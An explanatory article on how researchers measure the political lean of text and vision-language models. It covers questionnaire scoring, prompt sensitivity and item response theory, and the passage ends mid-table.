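# Political Orientation in Text and Multimodal Language Models: How It Is Measured and What the Results Show

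## Left, right and the models being tested

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its "political orientation" is where its output falls on a left-right scale. Researchers have been estimating this position since about 2023, mostly with existing tools for measuring voters, parties or legislators, and most models come out left of centre. A *measured lean* is the left-right position that one test assigns to one model. The term does not imply that the model holds beliefs, and another test may assign the same model a different lean.

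### One axis or two

The terms "left" and "right" go back to the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of the king sat to the president's right and supporters of the revolution to the left. The terms spread to other countries and came to stand for sets of policies. Roughly, the left favours social equality and redistribution, and the right defends property, established institutions and tradition.

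The views in each bundle are only loosely related. A voter who wants nationalised railways and a ban on same-sex marriage scores near the middle of a single left-right scale, as does someone with mild views on everything. Johnston and Ollerenshaw (2020), in *How different are cultural and economic ideology?*, therefore separate an economic dimension (redistribution, regulation, social insurance) from a cultural or social one (national boundaries, traditional morality). The two often correlate moderately and sometimes strongly, but the size and even the direction of the correlation vary by country. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, found in survey data from 99 nations that right-wing cultural and economic views seldom went together, and that a negative correlation between them was more common than a positive one.

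Two scales describe political positions better than a single left-right scale. The *economic axis* runs from state to market. The *social axis* runs from libertarian or progressive to authoritarian or traditional, and "libertarian" here does not refer to free markets. The *Belgium Questionnaire 2014*, a form for rating Belgian parties, describes libertarian parties as favouring wider personal freedoms, such as access to abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage, and traditional or authoritarian parties as valuing order, tradition and stability. The Political Compass test, the questionnaire that researchers most often give to models, uses the same two axes. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) also split their measure for models in two, citing research on the American public.

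Neither axis has a natural centre. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that the Political Compass has been online since 2001 and, as far as they know, has never been substantially revised. Some of its issues are now matters of consensus, and newer disputes are missing. Its zero point is therefore not necessarily where the average citizen of any country stands today. Sometimes the labels themselves are reversed. In China, "left-wing" groups present themselves as supporters of the Communist Party and its political system, while the people others call right-wing support liberal democracy.

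Left and right have some shared meaning across countries. De la Cerda, Sheppard and Zur compared how experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States place parties on the economic scale. They used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented parties that every expert rates, so that differences in the ratings reveal differences in how experts read the scale. They found small differences, and placements corrected for them correlated at 0.99 with the raw ones. So experts mostly agree on what a 3 out of 10 means. One country's typical party can still sit at 3 and another's at 6, so what counts as "centre" depends on the country. The finding covers only experts and the economic axis, so it is weaker evidence that the social axis is comparable across countries or that ordinary voters read the scales alike.

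### What kind of model is taking the test

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues a passage the way its training text might have. Given the opening "The minimum wage should", it might continue like a union leaflet or an economics blog. Developers then use instructions, example answers and preference ratings to turn the base model into an assistant, a stage called *post-training*.

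Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical approach to post-training. Gemma 3 was trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model and through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Some rewards came from running code or checking maths answers, and others from models trained on human feedback. People wrote most of the training text and supplied the ratings, so a political lean could enter at either stage.

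Developers usually release a *model family*, a set of models that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size or version. Size means the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so a 27B model has 27 billion of them. Gemma 3 comes in 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. Families attract researchers because they seem to isolate the effect of size, but the amount of training data can differ too. Google DeepMind trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B model on 2 trillion, so a gap in their measured lean could come from the data as easily as from size.

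The 1B model also differs from its siblings in another way: it cannot read images. The larger three are *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and answer in text. They belong to the wider class of *multimodal models*, which take in or produce images or sound as well as text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out how Gemma 3 handles a picture:

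1. Software resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels.
2. A vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, and the encoder computes a list of numbers for each.
3. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 lists.
4. A single matrix multiplication converts each list to the length that the language network uses for its word tokens.
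5. The 256 "visual tokens" go into the prompt next to the words.

From there on, one network with one set of weights processes both images and text. A photograph of a campaign poster takes up as much of the prompt as 256 tokens of text, and it passes through the same layers as a typed question about taxes.

Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the same three parts. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from the existing Qwen3 text models and first trained only the piece connecting the vision encoder to the language network, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion more tokens, a mixture of text and images. This changed the language network, so a political lean measured in Qwen3-8B can't be assumed to hold for Qwen3-VL-8B.

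The distinction between text and multimodal models is even less clear in newer families. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on a mix of text, images and video. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a family in which models of every size can read images. The 12B version drops the separate vision encoder and uses one matrix multiplication to feed image patches directly into the language network.

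The label "text-only" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it describes the test or the model. Debevc and colleagues gave a typed questionnaire to eight models: Gemma 3 in its four sizes, and Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B. The test was text-only for all eight, but only five of the models were, the four Qwen3 models and the smallest Gemma. The other three were vision-language models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise covers only ChatGPT's text responses, although the models it tests, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, can also read images. A typed test of a multimodal model is still a good test, but it gives no direct evidence about how the model would answer if a picture came with the question.

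### Opinion answers, slant and treatment

Studies of political orientation measure at least three kinds of behaviour, often under the same name.

Researchers most often measure a model's political orientation by its answers to opinion items. They give the model a statement, such as one about taxing the rich, and it picks an option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Political scientists use the word "ideology" only for ideas that are connected and stable, and Faulborn and colleagues apply a version of that standard to models. If a model agrees with both a statement and its political opposite, they do not count it as biased, because no position on the scale fits both answers.

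*Slant* is the degree to which people or another model judge a free-text reply to favour one side. A factually correct reply can still be slanted by what it leaves out. OpenAI found that when its models' replies showed bias, they mostly presented a political opinion as the model's own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's charged language.

Another measure is *treatment of political people and groups*. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) counted the good and bad things that models associated with parties and leaders. Democrats received 600 positive associations and 43 negative ones, while Republicans received 48 positive and 580 negative. These results suggest a left lean, but the study's Indian results do not follow the same pattern. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a prime minister from the Hindu-nationalist right, got over 70 per cent positive treatment, while the two Gandhis in the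 test got mostly negative treatment.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Lerner and Yvon had models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches from the traditional left and the traditional right better than those from the radical left and the far right, and they also did poorly on speeches from the Greens. Uneven familiarity with the parties' ways of speaking might produce this ordering, but sympathy for the left would not.

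There is no strong reason to expect these behaviours to agree, since different parts of training can shape them and different procedures bring them out. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has rewarded traits in training such as discussing abortion or gun control without taking sides. In conversation, a model trained this way may lay out both positions or decline to choose. Debevc and colleagues' main test, however, does not use a written reply. It records only the probability that the model gives to each of the four permitted answer keys, so it assigns a position to any model, including one that would never state an opinion in conversation.

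*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared scores from multiple-choice answers with scores from open text on matched questions across seven models. The two correlated at 0.58, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. They fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6 per cent of cases. That is less agreement than it sounds, because two unrelated sets of scores would match half the time if each split evenly between left and right, and more often if both fell mostly on the left.

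A model's opinion answers can be inconsistent with each other. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire and also had them vote on referendums. Their questionnaire answers leaned left, but their referendum votes came closest to the centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which is a bias towards the status quo more than a position between left and right.

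### Biased compared with what

Calling a model biased means comparing it with something, and studies use three reference points: the midpoint of a scale, the average opinion of a population, and equal treatment of both sides. The choice matters in practice because in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, while Anthropic wrote that autumn that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

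*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey question "Should abortion be legal?", with answers that range from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases. Suppose that a test scores "legal in all cases" as −2, "legal in most cases" as −1, "illegal in most cases" as +1 and "illegal in all cases" as +2, and that a model picks "legal in most cases". If bias is measured from the midpoint, the model is biased one point to the left. If bias is measured against public opinion, the model is unbiased in a country where the average respondent also scores −1, but two points too far left in a country where the average is +1. If neutrality means equal treatment, the model's answer doesn't show whether it is biased. A tester would instead ask the model for the best case for each side, and the model would pass if the two essays were equally thorough.

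The midpoint is the easiest of these to use but the hardest to defend. Besides the problems with old and local centres, a model can score at the midpoint by guessing. Debevc and colleagues averaged over several orderings of the options, so a model that guesses at random scores exactly zero, the same as a true moderate.

A population average at least refers to real people, but someone has to choose the population and the year, and a majority view is still one side of the argument. Stray and colleagues observe that researchers who measure against a test's zero or the spread of public opinion do not argue that either is neutral.

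Testing for equal treatment avoids the need to locate a political centre. Anthropic's version sends a model pairs of requests from opposing perspectives and compares the replies. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's position and a few bullet points for the other's. Stray and colleagues instead have people on each side of an issue rate a reply, and the best reply wins as much approval as possible while keeping approval equal between the sides. The two versions can disagree about a model that refuses every political request, because it treats both sides alike but may please neither. Both versions also require deciding first which questions have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Stray and colleagues limit these to disputes over values, and their list includes whether to tax carbon but not whether the climate is changing.

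## Political questionnaires and how models are scored

Turning a model's questionnaire answers into a left-right position takes only simple arithmetic, but choices at every step can move the result.

### From a statement to a score

A researcher first chooses the items, usually all the statements in an existing quiz. For example, the online political quiz 8values includes the statement "Oppression by corporations is more of a concern than oppression by governments." To test a model, the researcher writes a prompt containing the statement, an instruction and the permitted answers. A prompt that makes the model pick one of the listed answers is called a *forced choice*.

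A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next. To account for this, researchers can ask each question many times and average the answers. If the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, researchers can instead read off how likely each permitted answer is.

Researchers can convert those probabilities into a score in different ways. Debevc and colleagues use the probability-weighted average for their main scores, while *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses the most likely answer. The two methods could put the same model on opposite sides of an item. Suppose the probabilities are 35 per cent for "strongly disagree", 15 for "disagree", 40 for "agree" and 10 for "strongly agree". The most likely answer is "agree", but the weighted average falls slightly on the side of disagreement.

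Each answer then becomes a number, r. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) score answers to the Political Compass as −2 for "strongly disagree", −1 for "disagree", +1 for "agree" and +2 for "strongly agree". The Political Compass has no neutral option. On a quiz that has one, a neutral answer would score 0.

These numbers measure agreement, which is not yet a political direction. Agreeing that corporations are the bigger oppressor counts as left, while agreeing that private firms run hospitals better than the state counts as right. The *keying* of an item records which it is. A left-keyed item has k = −1 and a right-keyed item has k = +1, and the score is the mean of k times r:

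score = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + … + kₙrₙ) / n

Negative scores are left and positive scores are right. Here is the calculation for an economic axis with four items:

| Statement | Keying (k) | Answer (r) | k × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich should pay more tax | left (−1) | agree (+1) | −1 |
| Corporations oppress people more than governments do | left (−1) | strongly agree (+2) | −2 |
| Private firms run hospitals better than the state | right (+1) | disagree (−1) | −1 |
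| Less regulation of business benefits everyone | right (+1) | agree (+1) | +1 |

The products add up to −3, and dividing by four gives −0.75. Scores from this formula range from −2 to +2, so multiplying by five converts the result to −3.75 on a scale from −10 to +10. The researcher then repeats the calculation with the social items to get the model's position on the other axis.

Mixing left-keyed and right-keyed items guards against yea-saying, the tendency to agree with any statement. If half the items are keyed each way, a model that agrees with everything scores zero. The Political Compass lacks this balance. Törnberg and Schimmel coded its 62 items by hand and found 36 right-keyed, 20 left-keyed and 6 with no political direction. A model that always agreed would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about +0.26, which is right of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this strengthens their finding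 of a left lean, because yea-saying would have pushed the scores to the right.

Debevc and colleagues' scoring implies the opposite for the social axis. They calculate that a model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score +4.36 out of 10 towards the authoritarian end, so constant agreement would look libertarian. However, one of their own experiments fits Törnberg and Schimmel's count better. When a prompt told chat models to accept the premise of each statement, agreement rose sharply on several items, and all 12 model versions moved towards the authoritarian end. The disagreement matters because, if agreement did count as libertarian, a tendency to agree could by itself produce part of the libertarian score that most models get.

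### The Political Compass, 8values and the Pew quiz

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden created the Political Compass as a website for the general public. Its makers say the test applies to all democracies and acknowledge the influence of the psychologist Hans Eysenck and of Theodor Adorno, who studied the authoritarian personality. Visitors respond to 62 propositions and receive a score from −10 to +10 on each of two axes, economic and social. The makers keep the scoring rule private.

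Researchers work around this in different ways. Some papers, such as *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, enter the model's 62 answers on the website and copy down the result. Debevc and colleagues instead worked out the scoring rule. They submitted 372 random answer sheets, recorded the two scores returned for each, and fitted a linear formula to 322 of the sheets. The formula predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

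In this reconstruction, 18 items count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis, with no overlap. The remaining item, about whether a free market needs limits on multinationals that build monopolies, counts towards neither. When Debevc and colleagues tried each answer to it on the website, the scores stayed the same.

The reconstruction also suggests that a simple mean over the same items would come close to the official score without matching it exactly. Under the official rule, changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. Equal weighting would give the same averages, since it would divide 20 points among 18 economic items and 20 among 43 social items. But individual items differ, and the economic ones range from 0.75 to 1.38 points.

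The economic axis is noisier because it has fewer items. If a model answered at random, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. An economic score of −2 from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a lean.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the official language versions of the test may not measure quite the same thing. If a model scores further left in French than in English, the cause could be the model, the translation or both. The researchers therefore repeated the test with their own machine translations and paraphrases to see whether the gaps persisted.

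The quiz 8values has a similar audience but an open design. Development began on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2017, according to the internet culture site Know Your Meme. The quiz uses four axes: economic, diplomatic, civil and societal. Each axis runs between two opposing values, such as equality and markets or liberty and authority. Every statement has a published weight on each axis. The statement about corporations has a weight of 10 on the economic axis and 0 on the other three.

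The quiz adds up the weighted answers on an axis and compares the total with the highest total possible:

percentage = 100 × (maximum + total) / (2 × maximum)

If the maximum is 100 and a visitor's answers add up to 40 points towards equality, the result is 70 per cent equality and 30 per cent markets. The quiz also names the best-matching ideology, but its makers warn that this label is much less accurate than the percentages. Anyone can inspect and change the scoring. The quiz site CelebrityTypes hosts a modified version under the original's open licence, so two studies that both name "8 Values" may have used different tests.

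The political typology from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, is designed to describe divisions in the US public that party labels hide. The first edition appeared in 1987, before the organisation existed, and the newspaper company that sponsored it printed the quiz so that readers could send in their answers by post (Pew Research Center, 2021).

Pew Research Center published the current edition of its political typology in June 2026. It is based on the answers of 10,357 US adults to 30 questions about government, economics and culture (*About the Political Typology*, 2026). Pew used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, to sort the respondents into nine groups. The online quiz places each visitor in the group whose typical answers are closest to their own, regardless of which issues they care about most.

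Pew publishes its questions and explains its method, but the groups also depend on its researchers' judgement. For the 2021 edition, they had about 50 candidate questions and considered at least ten ways of forming the clusters. Pew acknowledges in that edition's methodology that even the order in which respondents are sorted can change the outcome.

The Pew quiz therefore assigns respondents to a group, not a position on a left-right scale. Törnberg and Schimmel obtained a position by giving 25 of its items a liberal or conservative direction and averaging the answers. This makes models easy to compare, but it brings back the single dimension that Pew wanted to move beyond. They ran their tests in April 2026, so they used questions from before the current edition.

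### Rozado's tests of 24 models

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports the most extensive early use of these instruments on language models. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok and models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families. The tests included the Political Compass, the Pew quiz and a copy of 8 Values on the quiz site IDRlabs. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests.

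A script sent each question in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. It placed each question between an opening and a closing phrase, chosen at random from sets of neutral wordings, so that no single phrase could bias all the answers in one direction. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to one of the permitted answers. Rozado checked 119 of these matches by hand and agreed with 93 per cent.

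If a reply contained no usable answer, the script asked again, up to ten times. About a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, compared with an average of 11 per cent across the conversational models. GPT-4's unusable replies often stated that the model had no political preferences. The retries let nearly every model complete the tests, but they removed the refusals from the scores. GPT-4's position is therefore based only on replies in which it picked an option, although a user who asked once would often have received a refusal.

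On the Political Compass, the conversational models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left and libertarian. On 8 Values, they scored higher for equality, internationalism, liberty and progress than for the four opposing values. iSideWith measures agreement with political parties. In its American edition, the models agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians. In the British edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

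Repeating a test changed the scores little. For the conversational models, the median standard deviation across the ten runs was 6.7 per cent of the average score. Rozado cites this stability, and the agreement between tests, in response to critics who compare such results to a spinning arrow. This is good evidence that the answers are not random, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on how researchers ask the questions, because all the runs used forced choice.

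The tests disagreed on some results. The Political Compass showed a large lean on the axis between authoritarian and libertarian, but the Political Spectrum Quiz showed no significant one. The Nolan Test classified most of the models as centrists, while the World's Smallest Political Quiz, which uses the same chart by the American libertarian David Nolan, put most of them in its progressive region. Since the models and the axes were the same, that difference must come from the items or their scoring.

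Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, in nearly the same place as a simulated test-taker that chose its answers at random. Rozado calls these results inconclusive, and the answers are too poor to show whether models acquire their lean in post-training. A base model may continue a question with text that doesn't answer it. About 42 per cent of the base models' replies were unusable, even with closing phrases such as "I select the answer:" to prompt a choice. Among 110 replies that Rozado checked by hand, the automatic matching agreed with the human reading only 56 per cent of the time.

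They also illustrate a general problem with scores near zero. A model can reach the centre by giving mild answers throughout or strong answers that cancel out, and Rozado thinks the base models did the latter. Debevc and colleagues separate the two cases by counting, for each model, how often the most likely answer to an item is an extreme option and how often it points in the left or libertarian direction. Random answers would give 50 per cent on both measures.

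Gemma 3 1B chose an extreme option on 79 per cent of the economic items, but only half its answers pointed left. Its score is near zero because its strong left and right answers cancel out. When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B chose extreme options on 21 per cent of the economic items, but 64 per cent of its answers still pointed left. The instruction made its answers milder but did little to change their direction. Without such an instruction, even the models with the clearest lean, the largest Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, gave left or libertarian answers only about 70 per cent of the time.

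In a short 2025 update, Rozado gave newer models four popular political tests and found that they still scored left of centre. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was closer to the centre on average, most visibly when Rozado combined all four tests. That average can't show whether Grok 3 gave more moderate answers than the other models or a more even mix of left and right answers.

### One attitude behind many answers

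Questionnaires remain popular because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Debevc and colleagues gave each model the whole Political Compass under 300 set-ups, or 18,600 questions for one version of one model, and other researchers can run the same test on the next release. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with people's. This works best with surveys such as Pew's, which draw on a random sample of the public, whereas the Political Compass only has answers from visitors who chose to take it.

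Averaging the answers, however, relies on an assumption from human testing that a common trait lies behind them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a psychometric instrument as a set of questions designed to measure a *latent construct*, a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as engagement at work. In a political test, the trait is an attitude, for example towards the market. Each answer reflects the attitude plus the quirks of one question, and averaging many answers should cancel the quirks. If no common attitude lies behind the answers, the average mostly reflects which questions the test contains.

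With human respondents, researchers look at whether the answers go together. A common statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with n items,

α = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If people who answer one item to the left also tend to answer the others to the left, their total scores spread widely and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. A high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single attitude, because the statistic assumes a single underlying factor.

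The check needs many different respondents, which are hard to get from language models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, ran 17 models ten times each. That gives 170 answer sheets, but ten runs of one model do not amount to ten independent respondents. *AuAu* had to remove items on which the scores never varied, and some of its statistical models failed because the answers had too little structure.

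*Plausible but Not Valid* reports a further problem with the measure psychologists use to compare the structure of two sets of answers. A value of 0.85 normally counts as a fair match, but with samples of language models, random structures could pass that threshold on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors.

A model may also answer consistently without holding an attitude. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used a measure of textual similarity to match items from established questionnaires on values and personality with definitions of the traits. The measure picked the right trait for 77 to 81 per cent of the items from their wording alone. A model could therefore answer related items alike simply because it has learned which statements tend to appear together, just as someone who has read a party's manifesto can fill in a questionnaire the way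 its members would.

Researchers can test this in people by checking whether their answers correspond to behaviour such as voting. Barmettler's comparison of questionnaire answers with referendum votes is a rough equivalent for models, and the answers did not match the votes.

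## How far the score depends on the way the question is asked

A questionnaire score means little if a small change in the prompt would have produced a different one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of this problem in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass test to a language model. Ten forced the model to choose an option, and only three tested whether the result changed with the prompt. In January 2024 they ran the test on ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and altered one part of the procedure at a time.

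### Dropping the forced choice

First they left the four options in the prompt but removed the instruction to pick one. Three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers, and the fourth gave a usable answer to only one of the 62 statements. The Llama 2 models gave usable answers to between 6.5 and 45.2 per cent of the statements. Even the two versions of Mistral 7B, the most compliant models, gave no usable answer to about a quarter.

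The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 the model wrote that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were plain refusals. So the usual response to a Political Compass statement was a discussion, which the test cannot score.

Prompts that force an answer worked better on some models than on others. Röttger and colleagues tried four, from "Only answer with the label" to warnings that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but both GPT-4 versions still gave few valid answers or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added a threat. A researcher who wants a full set of answers from every model may therefore need a different prompt for each, and differences between the models' scores could then come partly from the prompts.

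### Changing a word

For the next test they used the two models that had answered most reliably and swapped the question in front of each statement for ten near-synonyms. The statements, the options and the forced choice stayed the same. These are the wordings with the biggest gap for each model:

| Model | Question before each statement | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
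| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Both gaps are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's own chart for the 2020 election. The word "perceive" gave Mistral its more left-wing economic score but GPT-3.5 its more centrist one, so researchers cannot correct for the word by subtracting a constant. Changing the wording also sometimes reversed a model's answer to a single statement. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. Both models still scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

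Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. On the social axis, 85 per cent of GPT-3.5's changes and 69 per cent of Mistral's were towards the libertarian end. On the economic axis, about two thirds of the changes were towards the right.

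A weaker habit of agreeing could explain much of this apparent shift in ideology. In Törnberg and Schimmel's coding of the test, agreement is the authoritarian answer to 25 of the 35 social items with a political direction. If a model switched from agreeing to disagreeing on a random set of these 35 items, about seven in ten of the changes would look libertarian. The shift also supports their coding over the reconstructed scoring in which constant disagreement looks authoritarian.

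### Many factors at once

Changing one thing at a time does not show which changes matter most. Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt together in their 2026 study of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3:

| Feature of the prompt | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Preamble (none, or one of five disclaimers) | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction to answer | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
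| Answer keys (capital letters, small letters, numbers from one or from zero) | 4 |
| Order of the options and of the keys | 4 |
| Length of the political role description | 2 |
| Wording of the role description | 5 |

The last two features apply only when the prompt gives the model a political role to play. Without a role, there are 13,440 possible combinations of settings. The researchers drew 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which picks combinations so that every setting of every feature comes up about equally often. They repeated this at three levels of compression, storing each of the network's parameters in 16, 8 or 4 bits. They then estimated how far each feature's settings typically moved the score on the scale from −10 to +10.

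Prompt language was among the most influential factors, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction also mattered, as did the order of the options in some social-axis results. Putting the options before the question had a smaller effect than language. Compression, which many people use to run models on their own computers, had the smallest effect in the larger models. Reminding the model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. Telling chat models to accept each statement's premise had a much larger effect, raising social scores by 0.59 to 3.12 points.

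Gemma 3 12B averaged −2.73 on the economic axis. A typical change of language would shift that score but leave it clearly on the left.

These shifts are smaller than the two or three points that Röttger and colleagues found, partly because they reported the largest difference between any two of ten wordings, whereas Debevc and colleagues estimated a typical deviation. The studies also scored the answers differently. If a new wording turns a 52–48 split between "agree" and "disagree" into 48–52, the score for the most likely answer changes from +1 to −1, but the probability-weighted average only moves from +0.04 to −0.04.

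Röttger and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of zero, a setting that always produces the most likely answer. When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature, the models' uncertainty turned into greater sensitivity to the prompt. The effect was strong in Qwen 3 and slight in Gemma 3. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can therefore look more stable than it is.

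Random variation between runs does not fully explain the language effect. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that differences between languages in political text persisted when the researchers regenerated five models' passages at a temperature of zero. Language probably matters more on questions where the two sides speak different languages, such as a Greek-Turkish dispute over the Aegean islands, than on questions about income tax. In the study of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, changing the language moved the scores but usually left the political roles in the same relative positions, so the researchers suspect that the languages share one political map, with some drift. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 mostly international issues. When two countries with different languages were in dispute, the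 models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

Debevc and colleagues also let the models write an answer in English before choosing an option. In ordinary chat, scores moved about 0.7 points to the left and about as far towards the libertarian end, but only 12 prompts per model matched exactly and the uncertainty ranges include zero. Many more prompts matched in a comparison of Qwen 3 with its "thinking" mode on and off. With the mode on, the model writes out its reasoning first, and its economic scores were 0.33 points further left on average. Scores also varied less from prompt to prompt, with the spread on the social axis falling to about 56 per cent of its size with the mode off. Thinking mode therefore changed the average position as well as reducing the variation. The two modes used different sampling settings, so the reasoning itself may not be the whole cause.

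### What a score near the centre can mean

Even a perfectly stable score can be misleading. Take a model that answers "agree", worth +1, to everything. On a test with three right-keyed items and one left-keyed item, the usual scoring formula gives

(1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.5

and the model appears to lean right. On a test with two items of each kind, it gives

(1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0

and the same model appears to be a moderate. The content of the statements had no effect on its answers in either case. Balanced keying removes the false lean, but it also makes a model that ignores the questions look like a centrist. A simple safeguard is to report the two halves of the test separately. The always-agree model scores −1 on the left-keyed items and +1 on the right-keyed ones, while a real moderate scores near zero on both.

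The order of the options can also affect the score, because some models favour whichever option comes first. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the options in some prompts and the answer keys in others. A model that picks the first option regardless of the question then answers "strongly disagree" in one version and "strongly agree" in another, so its average score is zero, the same as for random guessing.

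Small models land near the origin of the chart because their left and right answers cancel out. When researchers gave one such model, Gemma 3 1B, a political role, only half its answers fitted the role, whichever one it was. A model with centrist answers would also start near the origin, but its score would move when it was given a role. Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 on the economic axis to +6.94 when the prompt described a supporter of laissez-faire, and to −7.42 when it described a Marxist. It must have been responding to the content, so its default score carries some information.

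When the models were given no role, the share of left-wing answers to the economic items rose with model size, from 50 to 71 per cent in Gemma 3 and from 55 to 67 per cent in Qwen 3. Larger models may therefore appear to lean further left partly because they understand the questions better.

The roles also exposed a weakness in the Political Compass test. When told to be authoritarian and left-wing, the models other than Gemma 3 1B moved 74 per cent of their economic answers in the requested direction but only 48 per cent of their social answers, which is no better than chance. Refusals were too rare to explain this. Gemma 3 27B, for example, played the role by rejecting a statement about racial superiority on the grounds of socialist equality and class solidarity. An authoritarian socialist might well give the same answer, but the test counts it as libertarian.

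### Separating silence from leaning

Forced-choice questions also assign a position to a model that would otherwise decline to answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, dealt with this by scoring whether a model declined separately from the position it took. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues in the United States, had experts review them, and asked each model how far it agreed, without listing any options. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

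They then used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simple average counts every item equally. Item response theory estimates from the data how much each item reveals. In the first stage, the probability that a model declines an item is

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the level of θ at which it declines this item half the time, and α is how sharply the item separates models that decline from models that answer. With α = 1.5, a model one unit above β declines 82 per cent of the time and a model one unit below declines 18 per cent of the time. With α = 0.5 the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, so the item distinguishes the two models much less clearly. The statement with the most weight in this stage was that government should put opportunities for growth ahead of economic equality.

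The second stage uses only the replies that took a position, and θ now stands for a point on the left-right scale. The method also estimates the distances between the answer options, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can count for more on one item than on another.

To give the scale fixed points, Wachter and colleagues trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama 3.2 1B, and collected 105 replies to every statement from each version. The models declined at very different rates:

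| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
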